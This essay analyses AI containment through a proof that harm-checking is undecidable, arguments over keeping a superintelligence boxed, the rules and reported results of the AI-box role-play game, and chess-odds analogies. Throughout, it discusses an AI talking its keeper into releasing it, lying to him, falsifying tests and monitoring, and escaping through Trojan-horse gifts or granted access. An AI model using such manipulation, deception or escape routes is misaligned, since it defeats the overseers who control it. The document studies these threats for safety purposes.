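1. Suppose there is a program, Harm, that takes any program and any input and always reports correctly, after a finite time, whether running the one on the other would harm humans.
2. Choose any program *T* and input *I*, and suppose you want to know whether *T* stops when it runs on *I*.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I* and then carries out an action that harms humans. Running *T* harms nobody, because it happens inside a machine with no connection to the world.
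4. If *T* stops, HaltHarm goes on to its second step and does harm. If *T* runs forever, HaltHarm never gets there.
5. Use Harm to check HaltHarm. The result is "harmful" exactly when *T* stops on *I*.
6. This works for every *T* and *I*, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Nothing can do that, so Harm can't exist.

For example, let *T* be a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. A correct harm-checker couldn't report that the matching HaltHarm was safe without settling the conjecture, because the harm depends entirely on whether the search ends.

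To apply this to superintelligence, the paper assumes that a superintelligent program could simulate any other program and that at least one of its available actions harms humans. If so, no general procedure can sort all such programs into safe and dangerous ones. Rice's theorem, a related result, implies that no general procedure can tell which programs are superintelligent either.

The proof is correct, but whether it shows that the AI must win depends on how the paper defines containment. Under its definition, a machine is containable if some strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". The quoted condition matters a great deal. The table compares four rules a keeper might want to follow for every possible program, assuming he has a perfect definition of harm.

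| Rule | Blocks every harmful program | Allows every harmless program | Can a computer always follow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | No | Yes | Yes |
| Block everything | Yes | No | Yes |
| Allow only what it can prove harmless within a set time | Yes | No | Yes |
| Block exactly the harmful programs | Yes | Yes | No |

The theorem rules out only the last row. A cautious keeper would be satisfied with the third row, where a program stays in the box if time runs out before a proof is found. He will refuse some harmless programs, perhaps nearly all of them, but he will not let out a harmful one. A sensible keeper would refuse the program built on Goldbach's conjecture without running it, because its second step is to harm people.

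The proof also covers every possible program, including ones that no builder would want. A method that fails on some of them could still succeed on the few that matter. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. When the researchers wrote their paper, nobody knew whether about forty machines with only five working states would ever stop. Volunteers settled the five-state case in 2024, but the general problem remains undecidable.

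Another objection is that Turing's theorem concerns machines with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with *N* bits of memory can be in at most 2^*N* different states. If it runs on its own for more steps than that, it must have repeated a state and will repeat the same cycle forever, so in principle someone could watch it to find out whether it ever stops. This is little help in practice, because a machine with only 300 bits has about 2 × 10^90 possible states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

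Time limits are more useful to the keeper. If he ends every session after an hour, it doesn't matter whether the program would have run forever. He needs to know what it will do in that hour, and he can find out what it will print by running a copy for the same time with nobody reading the output. It is harder to predict how the output would affect the person who eventually reads it, and this problem about people would remain even if every program were guaranteed to stop.

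Alfonseca and colleagues concede much of this. They note that people use smartphones every day without proof that opening an app won't start a nuclear war, and are confident enough for practical purposes. They doubt that the same confidence would be reasonable for a superintelligence, which may adapt in ways nobody can foresee. On restricted programs, they reply that engineers can prove useful properties of some software, such as train-scheduling systems, but a superintelligence that helps with epidemics or poverty would have to take in the state of the world, and they don't think proofs could cover that. This worry seems fair. It also repeats the argument from usefulness, since people would accept an unprovable AI because they want what it can do.

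Step 3 of the proof requires a program to run in complete isolation and harm nobody. The theorem therefore assumes a perfect box and shows that its owner sometimes can't work out whether it is safe to open. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) draws on several fields to argue that people can't fully control advanced AI, but a keeper can lack full control over what an AI would do outside and still be able to keep it in the box.

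### The case for the keeper

The keeper's supporters can first point out that he has to act to release the AI but can refuse by doing nothing. This alone doesn't help much if he may change his mind, so a serious keeper would design the job so that the outcome depends less on what he decides.

He could begin with a rule that nothing the AI types counts as a reason to release it. One group would question the AI but have no keys. A second group would hold the keys and decide on the basis of tests and inspections, without ever reading the conversations, so the AI's arguments would never reach them. This extends Wales's idea of the visitor without a key.

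The keeper could ask only narrow questions. Yampolskiy mentions oracles that know about a single field and answer only "yes", "no" or "unknown". The keeper could choose questions whose answers people can check, which leaves the AI fewer chances to mislead them. He could also keep each session short and wipe the AI's memory afterwards. He also controls how fast the AI runs. Chalmers pointed out that people can slow down the computer that runs a simulated world. If an AI thinks a million times faster than its keeper, running it at a millionth of the speed removes the advantage that Vinge gave his prisoner, although an AI that also thinks better than its keeper would still do so.

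*Superintelligence 13* quotes a review by Brian Clegg, who thought Bostrom had paid too little attention to cutting an AI's power by hand, if necessary by shutting down the power station. The same page quotes Kevin Kelly, who saw control as an ordinary engineering problem. Kelly expected people to reprogram an AI if they disliked what it did, and he found it hard to imagine engineers building one that nobody could alter.

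An off switch can be more useful to a group of keepers than to one keeper. Although it is dangerous to let any one of them open the box, the group becomes more cautious if any one of them can shut the AI down. Suppose three keepers watch a session, and each independently has a 50% chance of noticing that something is wrong. The chance that at least one of them notices and can shut the AI down is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. They will also stop some harmless sessions and lose an afternoon's work when they do.

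Under these rules, the claim that the AI must win looks wrong. If the keepers follow the rules and the locks hold, the AI stays in, however skilled it is.

### Replies from the AI's side

People who expect the AI to win can accept all of that and still doubt that anyone would follow such rules for long. Limiting the AI to narrow questions gives up most of what made it worth building. The answers people want most, about the economy, medicine or war, are often hard to check, and a keeper who acts on an unchecked "yes" has let the AI make a decision in the outside world.

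The inspections are another weak point, because somebody has to understand the results. Seeing the AI behave well isn't enough, since a dangerous AI also has good reason to behave well while people are watching. Armstrong has suggested a chain of AIs running from the superintelligence down to human level, each somewhat less capable than the one above, so that each AI checks one only slightly more capable than itself. Yampolskiy reports that Armstrong himself saw that meaning could get lost between levels, and that an AI in the chain might not be able to judge the more intelligent one above it. If that happened, people would have to shut down the whole chain and rebuild it.

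The off switch works only if somebody is willing to use it. Good warned in 1970 that a machine could influence who its operators were, and Feynman's visitors would be furious if the owner switched off the source of their cures. Chalmers thought that switching off a simulated world would be a form of genocide if the AIs in it were conscious. A decent keeper might hesitate for that reason, and the AI could encourage him to. Chalmers proposed leaving a bad AI in isolation and slowing its clock instead. This would kill no one, but the keeper would have to go on guarding it.

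Competition, which already worried Vinge, makes containment harder. A careful keeper could contain his own AI, but this wouldn't matter if a rival had connected a similar AI to the outside world.

The reply most relevant to Person1 is that he wrote the rules and can change them, so they protect him only while he still wants to follow them. Instead of arguing for its release, the AI can argue for a small, reasonable exception. No theorem establishes how often a determined person would agree to one after talking for two hours with someone very persuasive.

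## The rules of the 2002 AI-box game

The AI-box game tests this by seating a persuasive person and a determined person at two keyboards. The protocol that Yudkowsky posted with the dialogue drew on his first two games, in which the players had agreed only to talk for at least two hours and to keep the conversation secret.

Yudkowsky wrote that he had followed the AI player's rules voluntarily in both games. He wished he had thought of the gatekeeper's rules sooner, which suggests that some of them deal with problems he had run into. He matched each set of rules to one side of the dialogue. The AI player has to win by talking to test Person2's claim, and the gatekeeper has to stay and listen to test Person1's.

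### How the AI player can win

The players use an invitation-only chat channel that the gatekeeper sets up. Person2 had said that text would be enough, so the AI player can't use a voice or a face to persuade the gatekeeper. The channel is private because of the secrecy rule, which Yudkowsky wanted so that nobody could read a transcript and decide that the same words would never have worked on them.

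The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper really decides to let the AI out. Tricking him into typing "You are out" in answer to some other question doesn't count. Indirect escapes don't count either. If the gatekeeper accepts a complicated blueprint from the AI, or gives it a limited internet connection that a real AI could obviously use to get loose, the game goes on and he can still collect his money. Vinge's prisoner, who got out through helpful advice, would have lost under these rules.

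If the gatekeeper keeps the AI in the box, the AI player pays him a stake, which was $10 in the first game and $20 in the second. The gatekeeper pays nothing if he lets the AI out, so the stake gives him a small reason to refuse but gives the AI player no prize for winning. Yudkowsky called the stake the AI's handicap.

The players may not bring any other real money or force into the game. The AI can offer the gatekeeper any riches it likes within the story, but the person playing it can't promise him $100 afterwards, get a friend to promise it, or hire thugs to threaten him. Yudkowsky thought these tactics were creative but solved a different problem. A successful bribe would show that the gatekeeper could be bribed, which nobody disputed.

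A stake of $10 or $20 matters more to some players than to others. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (Datawitch, 2024) describes a game played without a stake. That sum meant nothing to the gatekeeper, a well-paid software engineer, and the AI player could not have afforded a stake large enough to matter.

Yudkowsky also suggested that the players publicly announce the game and the stake beforehand, and that the loser report the result. Either the gatekeeper reports that he let the AI out, or the AI player reports that he failed to get out, so neither can claim a win that the other hasn't admitted.

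### What the gatekeeper has to put up with

The gatekeeper must talk to the AI for the agreed minimum time. He can't turn away from the screen and listen to classical music for two hours. If he could, he would win without hearing any arguments, and the game wouldn't test Person1's claim.

The gatekeeper must listen for at least two hours, and the conversation can continue for as long as the AI can persuade him to stay. Yudkowsky told Finney that the second game lasted about four hours. He advised AI players to ask for at least two hours because typing takes longer than people expect. At forty words a minute, a player who never stopped to read or think would type 4,800 words in two hours.

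The AI can't lose before the minimum time of two hours is up unless its player concedes. Until then, the gatekeeper may not declare that the hardware will explode if the AI argues for its freedom. He also can't end the discussion by demanding something that a human player has no way to supply. If he asks for a cure for cancer, the AI player can say that the AI has provided one, and both players then treat the cure as real. If he wants a week to think, the AI player can announce that a week has passed and resume the conversation. The gatekeeper can accept the cure and still keep the AI in the box.

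The rules also allow only one gatekeeper, who has sole power to release the AI. He may ask the AI to answer "advice" from imaginary friends, but he may not consult his real friends or make the AI address an imaginary committee. Person1 had spoken only about what he himself could resist, so a game against a group would not have tested his claim.

Outside advice is one of the more obvious defences for a real keeper. *LLM Wardens* (2026) studies third-party oversight of conversations in which one side tries to manipulate the other. In one scenario, an AI in an isolated system tries to convince its safety operator to give it unrestricted internet access. The operator is in nearly the same position as Yudkowsky's gatekeeper, but may have help from a third party.

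### What the gatekeeper is free to do

As long as he keeps talking, the gatekeeper can resist in any way he likes. He can argue badly, ignore a good point, refuse without giving a reason, or drop out of character and remind the AI player that this is only a game. He can also make up his mind before the game starts, as firmly as he wants. Person1 had said he could always just say no, and the rules allow this.

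The AI player is likewise free to lie. The usual ethical limits on persuasion don't apply, and the gatekeeper has no way to know whether the AI is honest. Even if the AI player telephones outside the game to vouch for the AI's honesty, the call may be another tactic. If a real emergency requires the two people to trust each other, the AI player can concede.

It isn't obvious how much the gatekeeper has to talk. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* (2013), Tuxedage complained that the original rules let a gatekeeper type "k" after every message without considering it, or browse other websites during the game. Tuxedage thought this was against the spirit of the game and banned both. Yudkowsky's protocol does require the gatekeeper to remain engaged, which on a stricter reading already forbids some of this. But the gatekeeper also settles any dispute about the rules,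 and would presumably rule in his own favour.

The AI player may try to talk the gatekeeper into a different reading of the rules. Yudkowsky pointed out that the AI player can't break the rules without the gatekeeper's consent, and thought that getting this consent would itself show something. Its significance would depend on what the gatekeeper agreed to. If he took a bribe, it would show only that he wanted the money, but if he let the AI player make one more argument after time was up, that would be a small victory for persuasion.

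### The AI player makes up the test results

When the gatekeeper tests something within the story, the AI player decides the result. The gatekeeper can't announce that the cancer cure killed all the patients, or that he has read the AI's source code and discovered a plot. The AI player can also decide how the AI was built, so the gatekeeper can't claim that its builders programmed it to kill people.

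The reason is that the game assumes an AI advanced enough to rewrite its own code and disguise its thoughts. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, also expected an unsafe AI to try to falsify tests and monitoring to make researchers think it was safe. They concluded that a container has to protect the tests as well as prevent escape. Yudkowsky's rule assumes that this protection has failed completely.

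This rule affects the gatekeeper's position more than any other rule about the story. Many people wanted to keep an AI boxed until it had shown that it was safe, but the AI in the game can't show this, because a dangerous AI would produce the same good results. A careful gatekeeper should therefore ignore all such results. The rules allow this, since he can always reply that he doesn't care how the AI was built and isn't letting it out.

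By default, the gatekeeper is a character who knows the AI project intimately and understands at least as much about the risks as the person playing him. Players who want a more unusual setup, such as one where the gatekeeper is the US president or the AI was decoded from an interstellar signal, should agree on it beforehand.

### The game compared with a real box

Each rule helps one side, though a real box may not follow the same rule.

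| Rule of the game | Side it helps | A real box |
|---|---|---|
| A human plays the AI | Keeper | The AI may be far more skilled than any human |
| The keeper must talk for at least two hours | AI | The keeper can leave or cut the power, but the job may last for years |
| The AI player pays if the AI stays in | Keeper | Either decision could have enormous consequences |
| No real bribes or threats | Keeper | The AI might have real cures or fortunes to offer |
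| Only a voluntary release counts | Keeper | An AI that escapes through a trick or a gift is still out |
| Demands and delays happen instantly | AI | The keeper can wait a week and see whether the cure works |
| One keeper has full authority and no advisers | AI | The owners can require several people to agree |
| The keeper may refuse without a reason | Keeper | The keeper can do the same, if his employers let him |
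| The AI player makes up test results | AI | The AI may be unable to fake every test |
| The keeper settles disputes about the rules | Keeper | Managers, courts or governments may overrule him |

Some rules matter much more than others, so counting the rows doesn't show which side the game favours. The keeper probably benefits most from having a human opponent, who thinks no faster than he does, while Vinge's prisoner had most of a year to consider each reply. The keeper's shift is also short. Datawitch compared the game with guarding a real AI for eight hours a day, and 250 such days would add up to as many hours as a thousand two-hour games.

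The rule that helps the AI most is that the keeper can't leave or ask anyone for advice. People who build a real box can easily give the keeper shorter sessions and a colleague, but they can't limit a superintelligence to human ability without giving up much of what they want from it. So if a human playing the AI wins, that is a warning against leaving one person alone with a persuasive AI for hours. It is weaker evidence against boxing an AI in a laboratory where nobody has to do that.

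The stakes are harder to compare. Some readers of Datawitch's account objected that the gatekeeper knew no dangerous superintelligence would get out. A keeper who believed he might end the world would surely be more careful. But a real AI's offers would also be real, and someone with a dying child might find a working cure much harder to refuse than an imaginary one.

### Why the players don't get a fair chance

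Sandberg's role-playing version would have had a setting that gave people stronger reasons to keep the AI in. Yudkowsky treated it as a different exercise because his own players were trying to settle a disagreement, even if they found that the AI's side had no chance. He therefore had no reason to make the gatekeeper's job harder just because flat refusal was such a good strategy.

The game could undermine Person1's position but could hardly refute Person2's claim, which was about a transhuman AI. Yudkowsky admitted that although he sometimes called the game an experiment, its results were "strictly anecdotal evidence".

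Sandberg disagreed about role-playing, replying that experienced players don't need winners and losers. In his current game, one player had to be Dick Cheney, whose aims had nothing to do with those of the other characters, and the fun was in seeing what happened when the characters came into conflict. He thought the AI box was interesting for the same reason. This describes a good role-playing game, but it wouldn't have satisfied Person1, who had made a prediction about himself and needed to find out whether it was true.

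### Variants

The protocol ends with several versions that other people might try:

- The AI has to convince a whole committee of gatekeepers, or a majority of them.
- One gatekeeper plays an entire committee.
- The gatekeeper is physically able to free the AI but has no right to do so.
- Several gatekeepers can each free the AI, but may do so only if they all agree.
- The AI can also win with a Trojan-horse gift, which looks useful but secretly lets it out. A third person reads the conversation and judges whether this has happened.

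One person is a poor stand-in for a committee, since an argument that persuades the player could persuade every member. A gatekeeper who isn't allowed to open the box is closer to Yudkowsky's janitor with a cellphone, and would test whether the AI can get someone to break the rules as well as to change his mind.

The Trojan-horse version comes closest to Vinge's story, but it would also need to stop the AI player from making up the test results. Otherwise, the gatekeeper could inspect a gift for years and find nothing wrong with it. In Sandberg's version, the AI could offer people a piece of code but couldn't run it for them or stop them from examining it for as long as they liked. He had also played a game in which a posthuman character had no restrictions. He wrote that it was "deliciously frightening" to the players but not much use for planning.

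Yudkowsky thought the more complicated variants would take much longer than two hours, and left them to others. He also mentioned replacing the stake with an even bet, so that the gatekeeper would lose money by releasing the AI, but he wondered why anyone would want to handicap the AI further.

In 2002, Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who wanted to box a transhuman AI and said they couldn't imagine it persuading them. According to the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research, Justin Corwin later ran 26 games with no time limit against people he had approached. People who volunteer because they are sure they can't lose may behave quite differently from people who simply agree to take part.

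*The hardcore ai box experiment*, a more drastic version, removes the gatekeeper's duty to talk to the AI. The gatekeeper invents a world and describes what the AI sees there, and the AI doesn't know it is in a box unless it notices something wrong with the world. Even if it notices and calls for help, the gatekeeper doesn't have to answer. The proposal assumes that people are too easy to manipulate to be good keepers, so it gives the AI as little contact with them as possible. One reader replied that a clever AI would suspect a box anyway. Another thought the real difficulty had always been getting useful information out of the AI without letting it take over the world, which a gatekeeper who never answers has not solved.

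## Results of the role-played games and what they show

Yudkowsky got out of the box both times he played in 2002, first against Nathan Russell and then against David McFadzean. *Shut up and do the impossible!* quotes reactions from Something Awful, a comedy forum. Its members were amazed that anyone would agree to let him out when there was no real AI and they would get ten dollars for refusing. One thought either the games were fake or Yudkowsky had mind-control powers.

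People then began offering Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to let the AI out. These new keepers would lose a lot of money by letting it out, whereas Russell and McFadzean had stood to gain a little by keeping it in. Yudkowsky checked that the new keepers could afford the loss and played three more games. He won the first, lost the next two, and stopped because he didn't like the person he turned into when he was losing.

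The table lists these games and later ones that players have reported individually. "Held" means the keeper kept the AI in the box until the end of the game.

| Date | AI player | Keeper | Stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | AI player pays $10 if held | Released |
| July 2002 | Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | AI player pays $20 if held | Released |
| By 2008 | Yudkowsky | Carl Shulman | High; keeper pays if released | Released |
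| By 2008 | Yudkowsky | Russell Wallace | High; keeper pays if released | Held |
| By 2008 | Yudkowsky | D. Alex | High; keeper pays if released | Held |
| January 2013 | Tuxedage | A forum member | Not stated | Held |
| September 2013 | Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | Not stated | Held |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | SoundLogic | Not stated | Released |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Alexei | Keeper pays $300, or $750 if released | Held |
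| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Anonymous | Keeper pays $300, or $750 if released | Held |
| 2015 | A hobby role-player | A role-playing partner | None | Released |
| 2013 or later | A forum member | Anonymous | Not stated | Held |
| 2024 | Ra | Datawitch | None | Released |

Tuxedage played both sides, and he won one of his four games as the AI. *AI Box Experiment Update #3* gives his overall record as three wins and three losses. He wrote that he had faced four keepers, and he lost to three of them, so his other two wins presumably came when he was the keeper himself and only had to refuse to let the AI out.

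Including Justin Corwin's 26 games would triple the total, but the only description of results that may be his is second-hand. A reader of Tuxedage's earlier report recalled a series in which all but one keeper released the AI. The exception was a fundamentalist Christian who thought the whole field of AI immoral and refused to discuss release past a certain point. The reader called this memory extremely fallible.

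Nobody seems to have published results from games in which a real language model played the AI against a human keeper under these rules. The closest is a log from October 2025, in which someone told a model that it was taking part in a recreation of the AI-box experiment and should seek release. The model first responded by pointing out that the instructions were an attempt to give it a goal.

### Small numbers and missing games

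Yudkowsky won three of five games, or 60%, but five games are too few to estimate his true chance of winning precisely. The usual 95% interval runs from roughly 15% to 95%. If his chance had been 15%, he would have won three or more of the five games only about one time in forty, and if it had been 95%, he would have won three or fewer about as rarely. The results therefore rule out little beyond a very low or very high chance of winning.

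Even that wide range assumes that the five games were alike, and they weren't. Yudkowsky won both of the games with small stakes and only one of the three with large stakes. That could easily be luck rather than a sign that keepers hold out when they have something to lose. If you dealt out three wins and two losses at random among the five games, both small-stakes games would be wins three times in ten. The keepers differed too. Yudkowsky thought that the later ones were merely curious and didn't really believe that no AI could persuade them.

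The games that people hear about may also be unusual. Yudkowsky's page for the game still lists only his two wins from 2002, and he reported his losses in the 2008 essay. One reader, who had known only about the wins, decided halfway through the essay to bet $2,000 against $100 that Yudkowsky couldn't persuade him. Reading about the losses near the end made him even more sceptical.

Gatekeepers who win have little reason to write about it, since a post about saying no for two hours isn't very interesting. One reader of *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* had "predictably" won as gatekeeper and wondered how many other winners had never reported it. Another had won easily in about 2015. At least some winners do report their games, since a September 2022 post on LessWrong has "Gatekeeper Victory" in its title.

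The six releases in the table make up 46% of the thirteen games. If there were also thirty unreported games in which the keeper kept the AI in the box, the share would fall to 14%. But unreported games can't easily explain the releases away. If keepers gave in only once in a hundred games, six releases would take about 600 games on average. It is hard to believe that hundreds of games went unreported, because few people want to play the AI. Yudkowsky and Tuxedage both found the role so unpleasant that they tried to give it up, and a reader complained in 2013 that too many would-be keepers had nobody to play against.

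### From a human player to a superintelligence

The games matter because of what they might show about a much better player. The argument goes like this:

1. A human playing the AI has talked a determined keeper into releasing it.
2. A superintelligence would be at least as persuasive as that human.
3. A real keeper would be no harder to persuade than the keeper in the game.
4. So a superintelligence could talk a real keeper into releasing it.

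The first step looks sound if the players are honest. Some of the keepers who lost had been confident. Datawitch told Ra that losing was impossible, and the keeper in 2015 gave the AI a 0% chance because he intended to keep it in by any means. He released it after two hours and 32 minutes. The players had agreed that the AI would lose if it was still in the box after two and a half hours, but he had forgotten to look at the clock.

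The second step is plausible, but the human players had advantages that a boxed AI might lack. They shared a culture with their keepers, and often a forum. Ra and Datawitch lived together. Tuxedage advised people never to play against a friend, partly because a friend's arguments would fit them too well. Datawitch pointed out, however, that an AI that had read someone's private chats would also know that person well. Knowing the keeper doesn't guarantee a win, either. Tuxedage expected to beat Alexei easily because they had met before, but he misjudged Alexei's personality and lost. Controlled trials of AI persuasion test the second step more directly than any game between two people.

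The third step is the weakest. Datawitch, for example, knew that letting Ra out would harm nobody. Keepers may also have reasons to release a pretend AI that could not apply to a real one. A keeper who worries about dangerous AI might want the AI to win so that other people start to worry too. Yudkowsky wrote that he "just did it the hard way" and has denied using any clever trick or breaking the spirit of the rules, but a keeper could have had this motive without Yudkowsky doing anything wrong.

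Carl Shulman, who lost the one expensive game that Yudkowsky won, has given perhaps the best evidence for this objection. He said he went in intending to be indifferent to the money because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He also thought Yudkowsky couldn't win against anyone with a serious reason outside the game to hold out, whether money or status. So even in that game, the money at stake may have given Shulman little reason to hold out.

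Prisons offer a rough comparison. One of Datawitch's readers suggested that prisoners and guards play something like this game a million times a day, and that the prisoners almost always lose. Another replied that escapes weren't so rare, citing two security alerts about prisoners who slipped away from their escorts at hospital. Slipping away is different from persuading an escort to unlock the handcuffs, so most of the comparison still holds. Guards with ordinary training seem to refuse very reliably when the consequences are real, but they also face ordinary prisoners, many of whom presumably never try to talk their way out.

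The third step can also fail in the other direction, because the keeper may win a game that a real keeper would have lost. *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating* describes a game in which the keeper stalled for over two hours with rules, approvals and requests for clarification. The AI player never got out, but by the end the keeper had given the AI access to the records of 500 hospitals and let it release tiny machines into the atmosphere. Under Yudkowsky's rules, the keeper won, though a real AI with that much influence outside the box would hardly have needed to be released.

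### The secret transcripts

Soon after the second game, a subscriber to the Extropians list asked to see the conversations. Yudkowsky refused because he didn't want readers to decide that they would have resisted. He added, presumably as a joke, that he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password". A root password gives full control of a computer.

His worry about readers was reasonable. A player chooses arguments to suit one keeper, and someone who reads them later, in no danger of losing, will naturally feel immune. But secrecy also stops careful readers from finding out whether the result is relevant to real AI.

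*About the AI-Box experiment* (2011), a forum post, argued that the games show only that Yudkowsky can get someone to post a message saying they let him out. For all anyone could tell, he might have threatened the keeper's family, which a boxed AI couldn't do. Readers replied that the rules forbid real threats. The poster answered that he couldn't be sure of anything in a conversation he hadn't seen. Another reader pointed out that a transcript could be fake too.

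That reply answers suspicions of fraud, since someone who thinks both players are lying won't trust their log either, but it doesn't address flaws in honest games. A genuine transcript could show that the keeper gave in because he was bored, or because he wanted the AI to win for the good of the cause. The players might not see this as a flaw, so their assurance that they followed the rules doesn't rule it out.

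One of Datawitch's readers suggested that a trusted third person could read each log and publicly answer a few questions about it, such as whether the keeper let the AI out in order to spread the word about AI safety. Players have already done a little of this. A reader of Tuxedage's report said he had seen the logs of the game against SoundLogic and confirmed that it was genuine and that both players had kept to the rules. Alexei did the same for the anonymous keeper's game. Neither Alexei nor the reader explained why the keepers had decided as they did.

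Publishing everything would also have drawbacks. Datawitch had told Ra things that were too personal to post, and thought the conversation would have gone differently without privacy. Another reader added that a keeper who expected publication would have a strong new reason to refuse, to avoid being known as the sucker who let the AI out. That would be a problem for a private game about one person's feelings, but it would make the game more realistic, because the keeper of a real AI would have to explain to a great many people why he released it.

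The 2015 players published their log, with part of it reconstructed from memory after a computer restarted. This was a small test of Yudkowsky's prediction, with mixed results. One reader said at once that he would never have done what the keeper did if he had been worried about the AI, but he found the log very convincing about what would happen with other people. A second reader became much more willing to believe that an ordinary sane person might release an AI. A third, who hadn't accepted the results of the secret games as genuine, accepted this one and said he was confused. The player who won had expected Yudkowsky to object to publication, but Yudkowsky said by email that he didn't.

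The secrecy therefore seems to have done more harm than good. Readers of the public log did say that they would have resisted, but they could still learn something about how other people behave. A neutral reader counted the game as a fair win for the AI, but noticed a flaw that the players might have missed. The agreed backstory described the AI's builders as competent, which may have made the keeper a little more trusting.

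### Who agrees to be the keeper

These keepers were nothing like a random sample. Yudkowsky's policy in 2002 was to play only against people who were confident that the box would work, which made sense for settling an argument with them. But people who are very sure of themselves may be easier to persuade than people who know they have weak points, whom a real laboratory could try to hire.

Tuxedage chose his last two opponents by taking the highest bids, which selected people who badly wanted to see what he would do. Alexei paid $300 because he was surprised that keepers ever lost, and said afterwards that the money was well spent. SoundLogic couldn't imagine what argument might work on him and was curious to find out. A real keeper may also be curious, but his employers would presumably prefer someone who isn't.

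One reader wondered whether keepers on the forums where people play this game lose because they take arguments too seriously, a habit that most people don't have. Someone who feels obliged to change his mind whenever he can't answer a point gives the AI a large advantage, and Corwin's possible exception, the woman who wouldn't discuss it, had no such habit. But the people who build and guard advanced AI come from much the same crowd as the people on these forums. A laboratory would have to make a special effort to find keepers who don't care about good arguments, and might not trust them with its most important decision.

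Paying to play may also affect how keepers describe the experience. Alexei had given Tuxedage a 2% chance of beating him, and the anonymous keeper had given him less than 1%. After they won, they put his chances against an average person at 80% and 90%. Tuxedage had given himself a 90% chance of beating Alexei and an 85% chance of beating the anonymous keeper, which implied only a 1.5% chance of losing both games. He wondered afterwards whether he was good at the game or had just been lucky once, and whether his keepers praised him because they had paid so much. Both keepers found him impressive, but he has won one of his four games as the AI.

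### Some keepers and every keeper

The games are fairly good evidence for the modest conclusion that some people who were sure they would refuse to let the AI out can end up agreeing, even though they faced only another human and could have said no at any time. Yudkowsky wanted to expose this same overconfidence in Person1. Alexei learned the same lesson from a game he won. He said he had believed he couldn't lose because he couldn't think of an argument that would move him, and that this had turned out to be a terrible way to estimate the odds.

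One success is enough for that conclusion, so the small sample and the missing games hardly affect it. A particular person could still be right that he would never let the AI out. One of Datawitch's readers offered to play as keeper, betting his $10,000 against a challenger's $1,000, or up to ten times those amounts. A challenger with more than about a 9% chance of getting out would make money on average. The reader predicted that nobody would accept, and thought that keepers who lose don't take the game seriously enough. He may well be able to hold out against any human, but Datawitch had been just as certain, so his certainty isn't much evidence that he can.

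The games give very little support to the strong conclusion that no keeper could hold out against a superintelligence. Keepers held out in seven of the thirteen games, and no superintelligence has ever played. The games also can't show that every keeper is persuadable, because the results would look the same if only half of all people were. Yudkowsky called the results anecdotal, and said that whether this is better than having no evidence is "between you and your philosophy of science".

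The details of the defeats are more useful to someone designing a box than the overall score. At least three of the six keepers who released the AI did so after the agreed time was up, and would have avoided defeat by leaving on time. McFadzean and Datawitch each stayed for about four hours when only two were required, and the keeper in 2015 didn't notice that time had run out. Alexei had to leave as soon as his time was up, and Tuxedage suspected that he would have won a longer game. Staying late doesn't always lead to defeat, since the anonymous keeper stayed for five hours without releasing the AI.

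A delay before release might also help. When asked soon after the game whether he still stood by his decision to release the AI, SoundLogic was unsure at first, but after some thought he said he didn't. He said he had gone through a phase of wanting to let the AI out, which lasted quite a while but passed. A keeper in the game can't wait for such a phase to pass, because the rules let the AI player skip any delay. A real box could require a week between the decision and the release. SoundLogic's AI would then probably still be inside, unless it could keep persuading him all week.

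### Finney's proposal

In July 2002, two days after Yudkowsky announced the first results, Hal Finney suggested a way to test the keepers' commitment. Before the game, other people would ask the keeper in public why he wanted to keep the AI in and what he thought would happen if he changed his mind. They could also offer him reasons of their own. Anyone could then read the conversation and judge how firmly he believed that the AI must stay in. If he let it out anyway, the result would be much more impressive.

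Yudkowsky called this a very interesting point, added it to his page, and promised to suggest it the next time he set up a game. The idea fits the secrecy rule, since the public would see the keeper's reasons for refusing but not the AI's arguments. It would also give the keeper something to lose besides money, because he would look foolish if he released the AI two hours after publicly explaining why that would be a disaster.

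An interview like this would make the AI player's job harder, and it could expose keepers who secretly hope to lose. It would also ensure that the keeper had thought about what he was pretending to protect, though it couldn't make him afraid of a chat window. Tuxedage later did a small part of this. Before each game he asked his keepers why they wanted to play and how likely he was to win, and he published their answers. He didn't ask what they thought the AI would do if they let it out.

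## Chess at odds as a test of skill against resources

Thirteen role-played games can't show how much skill it takes to make up for a given handicap. Nobody has measured how persuasive Yudkowsky is or how much the keeper's right to refuse is worth. In chess, both skill and resources can be measured. When two players are badly mismatched, the stronger one can give odds, which means starting without a knight, a rook or even the queen. That player then has more skill and fewer resources, like the AI in its box, and anyone can look up the ratings and count the missing pieces. The result is clear, and a quick rematch takes ten minutes. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that the odds-playing versions of Leela, a free chess program, had played more than a million games by December 2025.

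### What a missing queen should cost

An Elo rating is a number for a player's strength. The difference between two ratings gives the score each player should expect, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating)/400)).

Players with equal ratings should each expect to score 0.5 per game, and a player rated 400 points higher than the opponent should expect about 0.91. An international master, the rank below grandmaster, is usually rated around 2400.

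*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, used chess ratings to argue that great skill can't overcome a large enough handicap. It put AlphaZero, the engine DeepMind revealed in 2017, at about 3500. It valued a pawn at about 200 rating points, a figure it credited to Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who now helps run Leela's odds games. Without its queen, AlphaZero should therefore play at about 1500. Its expected score against a grandmaster rated 2500 would be 1 / (1 + 10^2.5), or about 0.003, which is equivalent to one win in 317 games.

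The post deducted 2,000 rating points for the missing queen, or ten pawns' worth. Players usually count a queen as nine pawns, which would leave the engine with a rating of 1700 and an expected score of 1%. The grandmaster should win easily with either deduction.

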